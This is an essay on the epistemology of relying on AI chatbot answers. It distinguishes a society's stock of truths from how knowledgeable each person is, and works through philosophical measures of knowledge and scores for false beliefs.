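# Does Relying on AI Answers Make People Know Less? The Stock of Knowledge and What Each Person Knows

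## The claim and the argument behind it

Suppose a person asks a chatbot (a program like ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary language) ten factual questions in a week, such as which of two rivers is longer, what year a treaty came into force, or whether a certain houseplant is poisonous to dogs. The chatbot answers all ten clearly, and the person believes every answer. One or two are false, but nothing in the wording shows this, and the person never learns which ones.

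Whether this person ends the week knowing more or less than before is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. It becomes a question about whole societies once millions of people get their answers this way. A society's knowledge stock is all the truths it holds, counted once each, whether they are in someone's head or in usable records. Its members' knowledgeability is how much each of them knows, taking into account their errors as well as the truths they know. Both quantities are hard to measure, but one can clearly fall while the other does not. If a million people learn the wrong year for a treaty, they are worse informed, but the stock loses nothing because the right year is still in the archive.

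AI answers are now an ordinary way to find things out. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, about half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and roughly four in ten used them to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Many people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot, since six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Worldwide, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced more than a billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). It later raised the figure to 1.2 billion and said that ChatGPT handled about one search-like query for every five that Google did. The company did not explain how it had compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About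 20% Of Google's* (2026).

Users do not seem to feel less informed because of chatbots. In the Pew survey, about three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots hurt their ability to stay informed. This is weak evidence, since a person who believes false answers without noticing will feel just as well informed as a person who got true ones.

### Belief, knowledge and having no opinion

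Most philosophers think knowledge requires more than true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of Steve, who believes the Yankees are a good baseball team because he likes their pinstriped uniforms. He is right, but hardly anyone would say he knows it. Yolanda, who believes the same thing because she has studied the team's statistics, does know it. Philosophers have long puzzled over what Yolanda has that Steve lacks, and why anyone should want it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a traveller with a mere true belief about the road to Larissa will arrive there just as surely as one who knows the way.

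The argument about AI answers doesn't depend on solving that puzzle, because it can be stated entirely in terms of true and false beliefs. If knowledge does require good grounds, one can also question whether even the true answers a chatbot user gets amount to knowledge, since they come from a source that is sometimes wrong.

A third possibility, suspending judgment, matters more here than it usually does in everyday talk. Someone who has wondered which of two rivers is longer and left the question open has no opinion, true or false. This is a modest sort of ignorance, because the person is still free to look up the answer and likely to do so if it ever matters, whereas someone with a false belief sees no reason to look.

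Belief also comes in degrees. Philosophers and statisticians call a person's degree of belief in a claim a credence, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A person is well calibrated if their credences match how often the claims are true. For example, about eight in ten of the claims they hold with a credence of 0.8 are true.

In philosophy, testimony covers any learning from what one is told, in speech or in writing. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that much of what anyone knows, perhaps most of it, comes from testimony, but that testimony does not always provide knowledge, because people often tell each other falsehoods. Chatbots now supply truths and falsehoods in the same form. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that their output does not count as testimony, and emphasizes that a human speaker who asserts something generally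 conveys that they believe it and think it worth the listener's while. The argument here requires only that people treat the output as testimony, by asking a question and believing the reply.

### The argument

The argument has no single known author. Its parts appear in philosophy, psychology and research on how people use computers, and the numbered version is a reconstruction from them.

1. People take in AI answers largely as given.
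2. The answers mix truths with falsehoods, and users cannot tell which are which.
3. Taking in such a mixture lowers how much a person knows, even if the number of truths the person holds stays the same.
4. The sources that AI answers replace did less of this.

Conclusion: a population can become less knowledgeable while its stock of truths does not change.

The closest published argument is probably in Hila (2024), *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. Hila argues that people who rely on language models (the systems that chatbots run on) to think for them end up with beliefs whose grounds they do not understand, and that this weakens standards of justification across a society. But Hila's objection is to models that transmit information reliably, so it would apply even if all ten answers in the opening example were true, whereas the numbered argument is about the answers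 that are false.

Premise 3 is the only one that philosophy could settle without going out to look at anybody. It is also easy to misread, because in the opening example the number of truths does not stay the same. The person began with no opinion on ten questions and finished with eight or nine new truths. To find a loss one has to ask what the person would have done without the chatbot. Take the case where two answers are false, and compare it with some alternatives:

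| What the person does with the ten questions | True beliefs | False beliefs | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the chatbot and believes every answer | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Never looks into them | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Looks them up, settles eight, gives up on two | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Asks a well-read friend and believes every answer | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The chatbot user is worse off than the person who looks things up and sometimes gives up. Both hold the same eight truths, but the chatbot user has two errors where the other has two open questions, which is worse on any scoring that ranks an error below no opinion. Compared with the person who never looks into anything, the chatbot user has gained eight truths and two errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an error is relative to how good a truth is, and philosophers disagree about that. The chatbot user has more truths and fewer errors than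 the friend's listener.

So premise 3 is fairly safe as worded, but it covers only people who would otherwise have found the same truths and left the rest open. People may ask AI a great many questions they would never have pursued otherwise, and the premise doesn't apply to those. The argument therefore depends more on premise 4 than its place at the end of the list suggests.

A user could also avoid the problem by matching their confidence to the chatbot's accuracy. Someone who realised that it was right about eight times in ten could hold each answer with a credence of 0.8. They would be well calibrated without knowing which answers were wrong, and they would check before feeding anything to the dog. The argument works only if people accept AI answers with nearly full confidence, which is a claim about how people behave.

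There is decent evidence that many people do behave this way. The most relevant finding comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), in which people who received AI advice became less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This is how people come to give a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have left open. The literature review in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that researchers have repeatedly found people deferring to mistaken AI output when making decisions, which they call overreliance. Links to sources help less than one would hope. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that citations raised users' trust even when the citations were random, which suggests that few people check them.

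A more popular statistic is weaker evidence. In *Why AI summaries pose a danger to learning* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, Anne-Laure Le Cunff writes that users no longer click on any result in over 60 per cent of US Google searches, and describes people reading the AI summary and leaving with their answer. Some surely do, but the figure covers every search that ends without a click, including those where the user saw no summary, or saw one and did not believe it. People in the Pew survey also gave worry about accuracy as one of their main reasons for not using chatbots, so some of the most doubtful people may already avoid them.

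True and false answers from a chatbot are hard to tell apart because it can word both equally well. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations (false output presented as fact), suggests that an authoritative style may encourage trust or shallow reading. People often hesitate when they talk about subjects they don't know well, and listeners have learned to use this as a cue. They lose that cue when a source is equally fluent on every subject.

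The user could check the answer. *Epistemic Alignment* describes the problems they may find when an answer has citations: the cited source may not exist or may be inaccessible, it may not support the answer, or it may support the answer but be unreliable. Someone who checks for all of these has done most of the research that the chatbot was supposed to save them. When an answer has no citations, the user can judge it only by the chatbot's general reliability, meaning the probability that a given claim from it is true. From this, the user can estimate how many errors to expect in ten answers, but not where those errors are.

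None of this would amount to a decline if people's sources had always been just as bad. Newspapers, neighbours and web pages are mixed sources too, giving both true and false answers that their users cannot tell apart by looking. The best reason to doubt premise 4 comes from a set of randomised trials with 2,858 participants, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). Conversations with AI strengthened people's belief in true political information and weakened their belief in misinformation as much as searching the internet for themselves did. If that holds for other subjects, swapping a search engine for a chatbot leaves people about as well informed as before. But the trials dealt with politics and compared AI with web search, so the result may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot instead of a pharmacist. People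 also came to rely on search engines and digital maps well before chatbots existed, and the effects of that reliance are relevant to what counts as normal.

### Three worries that are easily confused with it

Much of the public concern about AI and thinking is about lost skills. A study at the MIT Media Lab, described in MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real or fake. They were 21 percent more accurate with a chatbot's help. By the fourth week, working alone on new items, they did 15 percentage points worse than before the study began, although about a quarter of them felt they were improving. This worry about what people can do without AI would remain even if the AI never made a mistake. The numbered argument is instead about what people believe while they are using AI. *The Impact of Artificial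 Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) lists dependence, illustrated by a driver whose GPS fails, separately from undetected errors that enter a person's own thinking. The two dangers can reinforce each other, since people who have become worse at judging claims will catch fewer false ones.

Another worry is that people will stop producing new knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a mathematical model of how this might happen. In the model, when people work something out for themselves, their effort improves their own decisions and adds to a common stock of general knowledge, which otherwise wears away over time. Accurate AI makes this effort less worthwhile to the individual, so people put in less of it and the common stock settles at a lower level. Eventually the AI's recommendations also get worse, because they depend on that stock.

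In the model, the stock of knowledge itself shrinks, whereas the numbered argument about mixed sources allows it to stay intact. A more accurate AI leaves the model's society with a smaller stock, but the argument about mixed sources weakens as accuracy improves and would fail entirely if a chatbot were never wrong. Someone persuaded by both arguments therefore cannot expect greater accuracy to solve both problems.

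The remaining worry is about deliberate lies, such as propaganda, fraud and machine-generated fake news. A liar cares about the truth enough to steer others away from it. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains why many philosophers think ordinary chatbot errors are not lies in this sense. They prefer to call them "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made with no concern for whether they are true. Whether or not that label fits, no one has to lie to produce the false answers in the opening example, so catching every propagandist would protect people from a good deal but still leave the person with ten questions with the same two wrong answers. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* likewise treats the possibility that AI could unintentionally worsen people's understanding of the world as a danger in its own right, though it also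 expects AI to spread knowledge beyond the small expert circles where much of it now stays.

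## How much a society knows and how much a person knows

Even when each truth is counted only once, "what a society knows" can mean at least four different things. It can mean everything in the society's records, or everything that at least one living person knows, which is the union of what individuals know. It can also mean what most people know, or what people can find out with a reasonable amount of time and money.

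How much a society knows often differs from how much each person in it knows. The melting point of an obscure compound may appear in a 1911 chemistry journal that nobody alive has read. A retired machinist may know how to get an old lathe to cut straight but never have written it down. Almost everyone knows that fire burns. Few people know the population of Paraguay, but anyone can look it up.

### Four people and five truths

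Suppose a society has four members, and there are five truths to know. A knows truths 1, 2 and 3, B knows 2, 3 and 4, C knows 3, 4 and 5, and D knows 4, 5 and 1. Between them they know all five, so the union is five. Each knows three, so the average is three. The four have no truth in common, although three of them know truth 3 and three know truth 4.

Any one of these numbers can change while the rest stay the same. In the table below, every change begins with A forgetting truth 1, which D still knows. The rows differ only in what A learns in its place.

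| What happens | Truths that someone knows (the union) | Average per person | Truths that at least three people know | Truths that everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A forgets 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 2 | 0 |
| A forgets 1 and discovers a sixth truth | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A forgets 1 and learns 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A forgets 1 and learns 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When A forgets truth 1 and learns nothing, the society still has all five truths, but its average member knows less. If B also forgets truth 2 and D forgets truth 5, the average drops to 2.25 and the union still contains all five. By then only one person knows each of truths 1, 2 and 5, and the union would lose a truth if that person died. The argument about AI answers concerns false beliefs rather than forgetting, but in both cases someone who looked only at the union would not notice the change.

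The average number of truths a person knows equals the size of the union multiplied by the average share of people who know each truth in it. At the start, the union contains 5 truths, and on average 2.4 of the four people know each one, a share of 0.6, so the average person knows 5 × 0.6 = 3 truths. When a society discovers things faster than it teaches them, the union grows while the share shrinks, so the average can rise or fall.

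None of the four numbers shows how evenly knowledge is spread among people. Suppose A and B know all five truths, C knows only 3 and 4, and D knows nothing. The union is still five and the average is still three. Three people still know each of truths 3 and 4, and there is still no truth that everyone knows. Every column of the table is the same as at the start, but D, who knew as much as anyone, now knows nothing. The knowledgeability of a population therefore has to include the distribution of knowledge as well as the average.

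The four people might also have a book that lists all five truths. If records count, the stock would still be five even if they forgot everything. It is less clear that this would be a stock of *knowledge*, since nobody would know any of the truths.

### Knowledge in books and in communities

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that knowledge could exist outside anyone's head. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) distinguished physical things and mental states from a third category, the products of the human mind, which he called world 3. It includes theories, stories, symphonies and even aeroplanes. A printed copy of *Hamlet* is a physical object, but the play is not any particular copy, because there are many copies and only one play. Popper treated Newton's theory of gravitation the same way.

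Popper's main argument that such things are real is that they have effects. People have used scientific theories to change the physical world far more than they have changed it with screwdrivers or scissors, and he held that whatever can affect physical things, even indirectly, is real. A materialist would answer that the printed copies and the traces in people's brains produce all of these effects, and that there is no theory that exists in addition to them. We can define the stock without settling this. Counting each truth once requires only that a thousand copies of one theorem are copies of one theorem, and both sides can agree on that.

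But world 3 is a poor guide to how many truths a society has. *Popper's epistemology and world three* (Irzik, 1995) quotes Popper's definition of objective knowledge as consisting of problems, theories and arguments, and of subjective knowledge as a state of mind or a disposition to behave in some way. Problems are neither true nor false, and theories can be false. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation are both in world 3, and they cannot both be exactly right. A library could therefore add a lot of objective knowledge in Popper's sense without adding any truths.

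The economic historian Joel Mokyr wanted a definition of knowledge that would help explain the Industrial Revolution. In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), he defines a society's useful knowledge as the union of everything about the natural world that living people have in their minds or can retrieve from storage devices. For any one person, he adds, other people's minds are storage devices too. A discovery adds to the union, as when A discovers the sixth truth, whereas learning passes on what is already there, as when A learns truth 5, which C and D already knew.

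Mokyr's union also contains falsehoods. It includes folk wisdom such as "an apple a day keeps the doctor away", and he thinks it pointless to argue about which parts are correct, because theories that people now reject had enormous practical influence in their time. That is a sensible choice for a historian of technology, but asking whether people are well informed requires a narrower knowledge stock that leaves out the false beliefs.

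His more useful idea here is access cost, which is what it takes for someone who lacks a piece of knowledge to get it. He argues that what a society can do with its knowledge depends on this cost, on how much knowledge there is, and on how many people share it. The access cost that matters is that of the easiest route available, not that of the average person learning the thing from scratch. Most people would need years to master the Schrödinger wave equation, which is basic to quantum mechanics, but an advanced physics student can learn it easily and everyone else can ask a physicist. When the access cost is high enough, it no longer matters whether a piece of knowledge is lost or just too hard to reach. Some knowledge does vanish, because people cannot write down every skill they have, and the skills they cannot write down die with them unless they teach them.

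Knowledge can also become easier to access when nobody has discovered anything. Postrel's *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity* describes Mokyr's account of how, from the late eighteenth century, people surveyed and catalogued craftsmen's practices so that the best methods could spread. Their works ranged from Diderot's *Encyclopédie* to handbooks and periodicals. Craftsmen presumably knew most of these methods already, so the cataloguers added little to the union of what people knew, but they greatly enlarged what a reader far from the workshop could find out.

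Mokyr counts the trustworthiness of sources among the things that determine access costs. Chatbots make it easier to get an answer, but if the answer might be false, getting the truth also includes the work of checking it. A user who skips the check saves effort but may end up with a false answer.

Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, goes further than Mokyr. Bird's *When is There a Group that Knows?* asks whether scientific knowledge could belong to a social entity and not just to individual scientists. In *Knowing science*, Bird (2022) holds that it does. He argues that science progresses by adding to a stock of knowledge, and that the scientific community knows what is in that stock.

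Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* presents fairly demanding conditions for a community to know something. The claim must be true, and the relevant members of the community must be able to access it. The community must also produce claims in some regular way, have methods that make those claims likely to be true, such as peer review, and use the results in acting or in further research, as when a new experiment builds on an old one.

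Bird illustrates the view with two imaginary scientists. Dr. Q. makes a discovery and dies with the results hidden away. She knew it, but the scientific community never did, because she did not publish. Dr. N. publishes a discovery in a reputable journal, and after her death everyone forgets it. Bird concludes that the community still knows what Dr. N. found, although no scientist does.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that groups act only through their members. If no scientist has heard of Dr. N.'s result, a community that approved a drug that the result supports would be right only by luck, and being right by luck isn't knowledge. She thinks the community is only in a position to know the result, like someone who has a letter but hasn't opened it. Povich answers that the result could guide the community without passing through anyone's mind. For example, an automated system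 could check old papers for sound statistics and send the good ones to another system, which recommends a drug, and somebody could then click "approve". The community would then be approving the drug because of Dr. N.'s paper rather than by luck.

Lackey also considers a version of the case in which most scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr. N. found, teach the falsehood in lectures and approve drugs that depend on it. She argues that this belief would cancel whatever knowledge the community had. Povich replies that the published result might instead undermine the widespread belief, since the result is true, reliably produced and easy to access. Either way, this is an extreme case of the situation at issue in the argument about AI answers, where the truth is archived but the people who ought to know it are wrong about it.

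Other philosophers disagree about whether a group can know something that none of its members knows. *Knowing Science, by Alexander Bird*, a review of the 2022 book, argues that it can't. *Nonreductive group knowledge revisited* defends a position in between, that some group knowledge goes beyond what the members know but all of it depends on facts about individuals.

We can define the stock without settling this question, so long as it is clear which truths go in. Dr. N.'s result is in the records, but nobody remembers it. It is harder to say whether the result is accessible. Bird treats publication as enough, but Mokyr observes that much knowledge consists of knowing that something is known and how to find it, and by hypothesis nobody remembers that Dr. N. found anything. A researcher with a good index might come across the paper in a few minutes, but without one it might be no more accessible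 than if it were in Dr. Q.'s drawer. For the argument about AI, the most sensible definition of the stock is what people know plus the records that someone who wanted an answer could realistically find and read. This includes Dr. N.'s paper if a search would find it.

### Whether knowing more means knowing more truths

In the four-person example, every truth counted equally, so any two people who each knew three truths knew the same amount. Treanor (2013) argues in *The Measure of Knowledge* that counting truths equally is a mistake, and that philosophers have no good account of what it is for one person to know more than another.

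One of Treanor's arguments relies on there being infinitely many truths, which most philosophers would grant. Someone who learns a million of them still has infinitely many left, because removing a million items from an infinite collection doesn't change its size. If ignorance were measured by how many truths a person lacks, every adult would be exactly as ignorant as they were at the age of ten. Treanor makes the same point by imagining someone who knows precisely the truths that you don't. Someone who knows everything you didn't know at ten must know more than someone who knows everything you don't know today, because you were missing more at ten, yet both of them know infinitely many truths.

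One person still knows more than another, however many truths there are, if the first knows everything the second knows and something else besides. But one person's knowledge seldom includes all of another's, and Treanor points out that he knew things at ten that he doesn't know now. Comparing people on a fixed list, such as the five truths above or the items in a test, also avoids the infinity problem because the list is finite.

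It still requires saying what counts as *one* truth. Treanor takes an example from the philosopher Michael Williams, who believes that his dog is in the garden. Does he also believe that the dog is not in the house, and not in Siberia? If these are separate beliefs, he has a huge number of them, and if they are all part of the original one, it is hard to say where that belief stops. Treanor suspects that belief is more like soup than marbles. One can ask how much of it there is, but the number of pieces depends on how one divides it.

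Treanor also argues that even if truths can be counted, the count doesn't measure how much a person knows. In his example, Smith travels the world and learns everything in the thirty-volume *Encyclopedia Britannica*, all of which is assumed to be true. Jones has spent his whole life in a small room with no windows, no visitors and nothing to read. He passes the time by pulling out a crude tape measure and memorising each reading. When Smith learns how plants turn carbon dioxide into organic compounds, Jones learns that on his 25,234,344th pull the tape read about 43 inches. Jones works fast enough to learn as many truths as Smith. Treanor thinks it is obvious that Smith knows far more and that Jones is almost completely ignorant.

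Treanor thinks Smith's truths teach more about the world, and that this is not a matter of how interesting or useful they are. A tailor might care more about learning that a certain shirt has an even number of threads than about learning that the universe expanded enormously just after the Big Bang. Treanor thinks the tailor would still learn more about the world from the fact about the universe.

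Distance may be a better measure than the number of truths. Philosophers describe some possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, as closer to the actual world than others. On the distance model, a person's ignorance is measured by how far the actual world is from the furthest world that fits with what the person knows. A world without electrons is very unlike this one, so learning that there are electrons rules out some very distant worlds, whereas learning the number of threads in the shirt rules out only a world with one thread more or less.

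Treanor thinks the distance model is closer to the truth, but he rejects it. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this model a person could study mathematics for a lifetime and know no more at the end. The model has a similar problem with anything that follows from what a person already knows. If the facts about fundamental particles fix all the facts of biology, then someone who knew the particle facts could learn nothing more from a biologist, which is absurd. A more basic problem is that nobody has a good account of what makes one world closer than another, except that it is more similar overall.

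Treanor therefore defines knowing more directly in terms of similarity. On his proposal, a person knows more when the picture of the world that their knowledge gives them is more similar to the world. This picture can leave things out, just as one portrait of Genghis Khan can be a better likeness than another even if neither shows when he was born or whether he ever tasted spearmint. The proposal gives the right result for Smith and Jones. It also works for mathematics, because a person's picture of how numbers behave can be more or less similar to how they actually behave.

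The weakness of this account is that, as Treanor admits, nobody can say very precisely what similarity is. The account requires an overall similarity that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and some philosophers deny that there is one. A street map and an aerial photograph both resemble a city, but which resembles it more may depend on whether one wants to drive through it or count its trees. If all comparisons are like that, there may be no answer to who knows more until someone says what they want to know about.

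### Counting the answers a person can rule out

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote starts from roughly that thought. Most people who are told that Dorcas knows more than Xenia would want to ask "About what?" He proposes to measure a person's knowledge relative to a question, by counting how many of the question's possible complete answers that knowledge rules out.

His example is the question of who came to a party. With two possible guests, *a* and *b*, there are four complete answers: neither came, only *a* came, only *b* came, or both did. Someone who knows that *a* came can rule out two of these. Someone who knows only that *b* came if *a* did can rule out just one, that *a* came alone. Someone who knows that both came can rule out three, which settles the question. Ignorance is the number of answers still open, so it falls by as much as knowledge rises. Because the question has a finite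 number of answers, counting them this way avoids problems with infinity.

The scores rank people well, but equal differences in score don't always mean equal differences in knowledge. With *n* possible guests there are 2ⁿ complete answers, and a person who knows for certain whether *k* of the guests came can rule out 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them. With ten guests, finding out about the first rules out 512 of the 1,024 answers, finding out about the second rules out another 256, and finding out about the tenth rules out only one, but nobody would say they learned 512 times as much from finding out about the first guest as from finding out about the last. Habgood-Coote leaves open whether each answer ruled out should count equally.

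Comparisons between subjects are harder still. Suppose a person can rule out three of the four possible answers to one question and sixteen of the sixty-four possible answers to another. If we count the answers ruled out, she knows more about the second question, although she knows the complete answer to the first. If we use proportions instead, a complete answer to a tiny question would count as more knowledge than a good partial answer to an enormous one. Some questions also have infinitely many answers, such as which points in space and time contain an electron. Habgood-Coote suggests counting individual facts in such cases, as a stopgap.

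His measure gives an odd but defensible result for the man with the tape measure. Jones knows vastly more than Smith about what the tape read on each pull, but Smith knows more about how plants grow. Treanor also wants to say that Smith knows more overall, and Habgood-Coote doubts that anyone has much use for that comparison. He has a point about plumbers, since a person with a burst pipe only cares who knows more about pipes. But people who worry that a society is becoming less knowledgeable usually mean knowledge in general, and they would not be reassured to hear that its members know more than ever about tape measure readings.

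Another limit of Habgood-Coote's measure, which matters for AI answers, is that it counts only knowledge and ignores false beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that *a* stayed at home gets the same score as someone with no opinion, if they are otherwise alike. The measure shows how much a person has found out, and how much to deduct for errors is a separate question.

### Trivial answers and connected ones

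Suppose Lena asks a chatbot two hundred unrelated questions in a month, such as how tall a television presenter is and how many steps a lighthouse has, and every answer is true. Tomas spends the same month learning how tides work and learns thirty truths, most of which have some bearing on the others. If knowledge were measured by counting truths, Lena would have gained more than six times as much as Tomas.

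Philosophers have also argued about cases like Lena's because they seem to show that people who want to find things out are not really after truth. If they were, the reasoning goes, they would want every truth equally. Ernest Sosa, whom Treanor quotes, imagines someone stuck in a dentist's waiting room with nothing to read but the telephone book. The book is full of truths, yet hardly anyone would feel they were missing something valuable by not reading it. A cubic foot of the Sahara contains any number of further truths about how far each grain of sand is from the next.

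Treanor replies that the same argument would prove that gold miners are not after gold. Every piece of gold is equally gold, yet miners prefer nuggets to dust, and a great vein to either, because there is more gold in it. In his view, trivial truths are like gold dust, because each one is true but there is very little to know in it. If that is right, Lena's two hundred answers may amount to less knowledge than Tomas's thirty.

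How much a person learns from unconnected answers depends on what she asks. Two hundred answers about how two hundred countries choose their governments would greatly improve her picture of the world, even if no answer helped to explain another. Breadth and depth both make that picture more accurate, and nobody has a formula for trading one against the other. A fact that barely improves the picture can still be important. Knowing that a particular houseplant is poisonous to dogs, for example, could save a dog's life.

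On Habgood-Coote's account, Lena knows more about the lighthouse and Tomas knows more about tides, and nobody can add these up without first choosing a larger question that covers both. The account also shows something that comparing totals misses, which is that a truth connecting other truths can rule out more answers than an isolated one. Suppose the tide turns three times at a harbour between dawn and dusk, and the question is whether each turn was a high tide or a low one. There are eight possible answers. If Lena learns from a chatbot that the first turn was high, she can rule out four. Tomas knows that high and low tides alternate, so he can rule out six without looking at the sea, leaving only high, low, high and low, high, low. Once he learns that the first was high, he has the whole answer, whereas Lena would need to ask two more questions.

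Knowing that tides alternate also helps at other harbours and on other days. A chatbot can tell Lena this, and if she takes it in, she gains the same advantage. Trivial answers are a problem because of what people ask and what they do with the reply, and the problem would be the same with a printed almanac.

### What understanding adds

Tomas seems to understand tides, not just know thirty things about them. To take a simpler case, Treanor notes that a person who knows that ice floats on water *because it is less dense than water* knows more than one who knows only that it floats. But a person could pick up that explanation from a chatbot, believe it, and repeat it on request without being able to apply it. Someone who understands it can work out that ice would sink in a less dense liquid, such as pure alcohol.

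The second person seems to have an ability to get from one truth to the next, and to cope with a question that nobody has asked before. Knowing more truths, such as the general rule about floating and the fact that it applies to alcohol, is not enough, because someone could memorise those as well and still not see how any of them follows from the others. A good measure of knowledge may therefore not include understanding. Hila worries that language models will lead people to hold beliefs whose grounds they do not understand. People would then lose this ability, and that could happen even if every answer were correct.

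Some philosophers also doubt that understanding must consist entirely of truths. An engineer who uses Newton's theory to design a bridge surely understands why the bridge stays up, although the theory is not exactly right. If so, a person's understanding could improve even as they accepted a few falsehoods, provided these were useful simplifications. In a related dispute about science as a whole, *Science is more than knowing* (Shan, 2023) argues, against Bird, that the accumulation of knowledge cannot fully account for scientific progress.

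A society can function even when each person understands little. Mokyr notes that a plumber can learn to fix leaks without studying hydraulics, and that he himself typed his paper on a computer whose workings he barely understood. Somebody must once have understood those workings for the computer to exist. He also thinks that people generally acquire better skills when they learn more of the underlying theory. A book can contain an explanation, but only someone who reads it can understand it. Understanding therefore could not survive in a journal after everyone had lost it, as knowledge does in the case of Dr. N.

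Writers differ somewhat on whether being knowledgeable implies understanding. Rao, in *Strange Knowledgeability*, thinks it depends on the quality of what a person knows as well as the quantity. His example is Sherlock Holmes, who knew a vast amount but chose it oddly. According to Watson, Holmes knew nothing of literature or astronomy but could tell which part of London the mud on his trousers had come from. Rao argues that what people know shapes what they can notice and ask, so the more there is to look up, the more they need to know already. His essay offers no data for this, but it fits Tomas well enough, since someone who knows that tides alternate can see at once which single fact to ask for.

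In ordinary speech, "knowledgeable" suggests understanding but doesn't require it. People expect someone who is knowledgeable about wine to have something sensible to say about a bottle they have never tried, but they also call quiz champions knowledgeable without asking them to explain their answers. A measure of knowledgeability should therefore leave understanding out so that researchers can test for it separately, because a person can gain one without the other. Someone who read only accurate AI summaries for a year might become far more knowledgeable and still be unable to predict whether an ice cube would float in a glass of alcohol.

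## How false beliefs count against true ones

If we measure knowledge by counting truths or by counting the answers a person can rule out, errors don't lower the score. Premise 3 of the argument about AI answers is that taking in falsehoods along with truths makes people less knowledgeable. Whether that is true depends on how much an error should count against what a person knows.

In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", the American philosopher William James observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that pursuing one can get in the way of the other. A person who believed nothing would never be wrong, and a person who believed everything they heard would pick up many truths. James was arguing against W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician who had written in 1877 that nobody should believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general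 telling his soldiers to keep out of battle to avoid getting hurt. He thought that temperament determines how much people fear error compared with how much they want truth, and that Clifford's rule only reflected Clifford's own temperament.

Neither man would have told the chatbot user to believe all ten answers. James thought it wise to wait for the evidence when nothing forces a decision, and someone asking the year of a treaty can usually wait. If the dog has just eaten the houseplant, its owner has to decide right away, and acting on an answer that is probably right may be better than doing nothing.

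### Scoring true and false beliefs

The philosopher Alvin Goldman turned the two aims into a way of evaluating how people get information. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) judges a social practice, such as asking a friend or reading a newspaper, by whether it tends to bring people closer to the truth. He calls the underlying view veritism. Pritchard (2016) explains in *Veritism and Epistemic Value* that veritists think true belief is the only thing worth having for its own sake from a purely intellectual point of view, and that good evidence and reliable methods matter because they lead to it.

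Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, describes two ways Goldman scores beliefs. In the simpler way, a person gets 1 for believing the true answer to a question, 0.5 for having no opinion and 0 for believing a false answer. On ten questions, a chatbot user who believes eight true answers and two false ones scores 8. Someone who never looks into the questions and has no opinion on any of them scores 5. Someone who looks them up, finds eight true answers and has no opinion on the other two scores 9.

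Goldman's main proposal uses credences. A person's score on a question is their credence in the true answer, so someone who is 0.8 confident that it will rain tomorrow scores 0.8 if it does rain. To evaluate a practice, Goldman averages the scores of everyone it affects. His example has four people who wonder about the same claim, which is in fact true:

| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
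| First person | .40 | .70 |
| Second person | .70 | .90 |
| Third person | .90 | .60 |
| Fourth person | .20 | .80 |
| Average | .55 | .75 |

The practice has raised the group's average by .20, so this use counts in its favor, though a full evaluation would also average over many other uses. But the third person started closest to the truth and ended up furthest from it. If AI answers had this effect on a whole population, people would be better informed on average, even though some of the best informed had become less so.

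The four people from the previous section, A, B, C and D, illustrate the opposite problem, in which the usual totals don't show a loss. Each knows three of five truths and at first has no opinion on the other two questions. Suppose each then comes to believe a false answer to both of those questions. Together they still know all five truths, and each still knows three. But if a true belief counts +1, no opinion 0 and a false belief −1, the average score falls from 3 to 1.

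The errors also make the group's knowledge harder to use, even though the group has lost none of it. Before the errors, a newcomer who asked all four people about truth 1 would have got the right answer from A and D and no answer from B and C. Now the newcomer gets two right answers and two wrong ones. The same happens with truths 2 and 5, so asking the group no longer settles three of the five questions.

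So premise 3 holds for these four as long as a false belief counts at all against true ones. How much it counts matters more for someone who asks a chatbot about things they had no opinion on, because they will normally gain true beliefs as well as false ones.

### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a true belief is worth 1 point, having no opinion is worth 0, and a false belief costs *w* points. This *w* is the error penalty. If a source is right with probability *a*, believing one of its answers has an expected score of

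*a* − *w*(1 − *a*).

This is greater than 0, the score for having no opinion, only if

*a* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran, 2015) derives the same threshold in a more general form, where a true belief can be worth any amount. *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) recounts that the philosopher Carl Hempel had noticed a special case much earlier, in which truths and errors count equally and a person does best to believe whatever is more than 50% likely. Goldman's simpler scoring also gives a 50% threshold, because it scores a true belief half a point above no opinion and a false one half a point below.

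The table applies the formula to ten questions on which the user had no opinion.

| Error penalty | Break-even accuracy | Score if 8 of 10 answers are true | Score if 9 of 10 answers are true |
|---|---|---|---|
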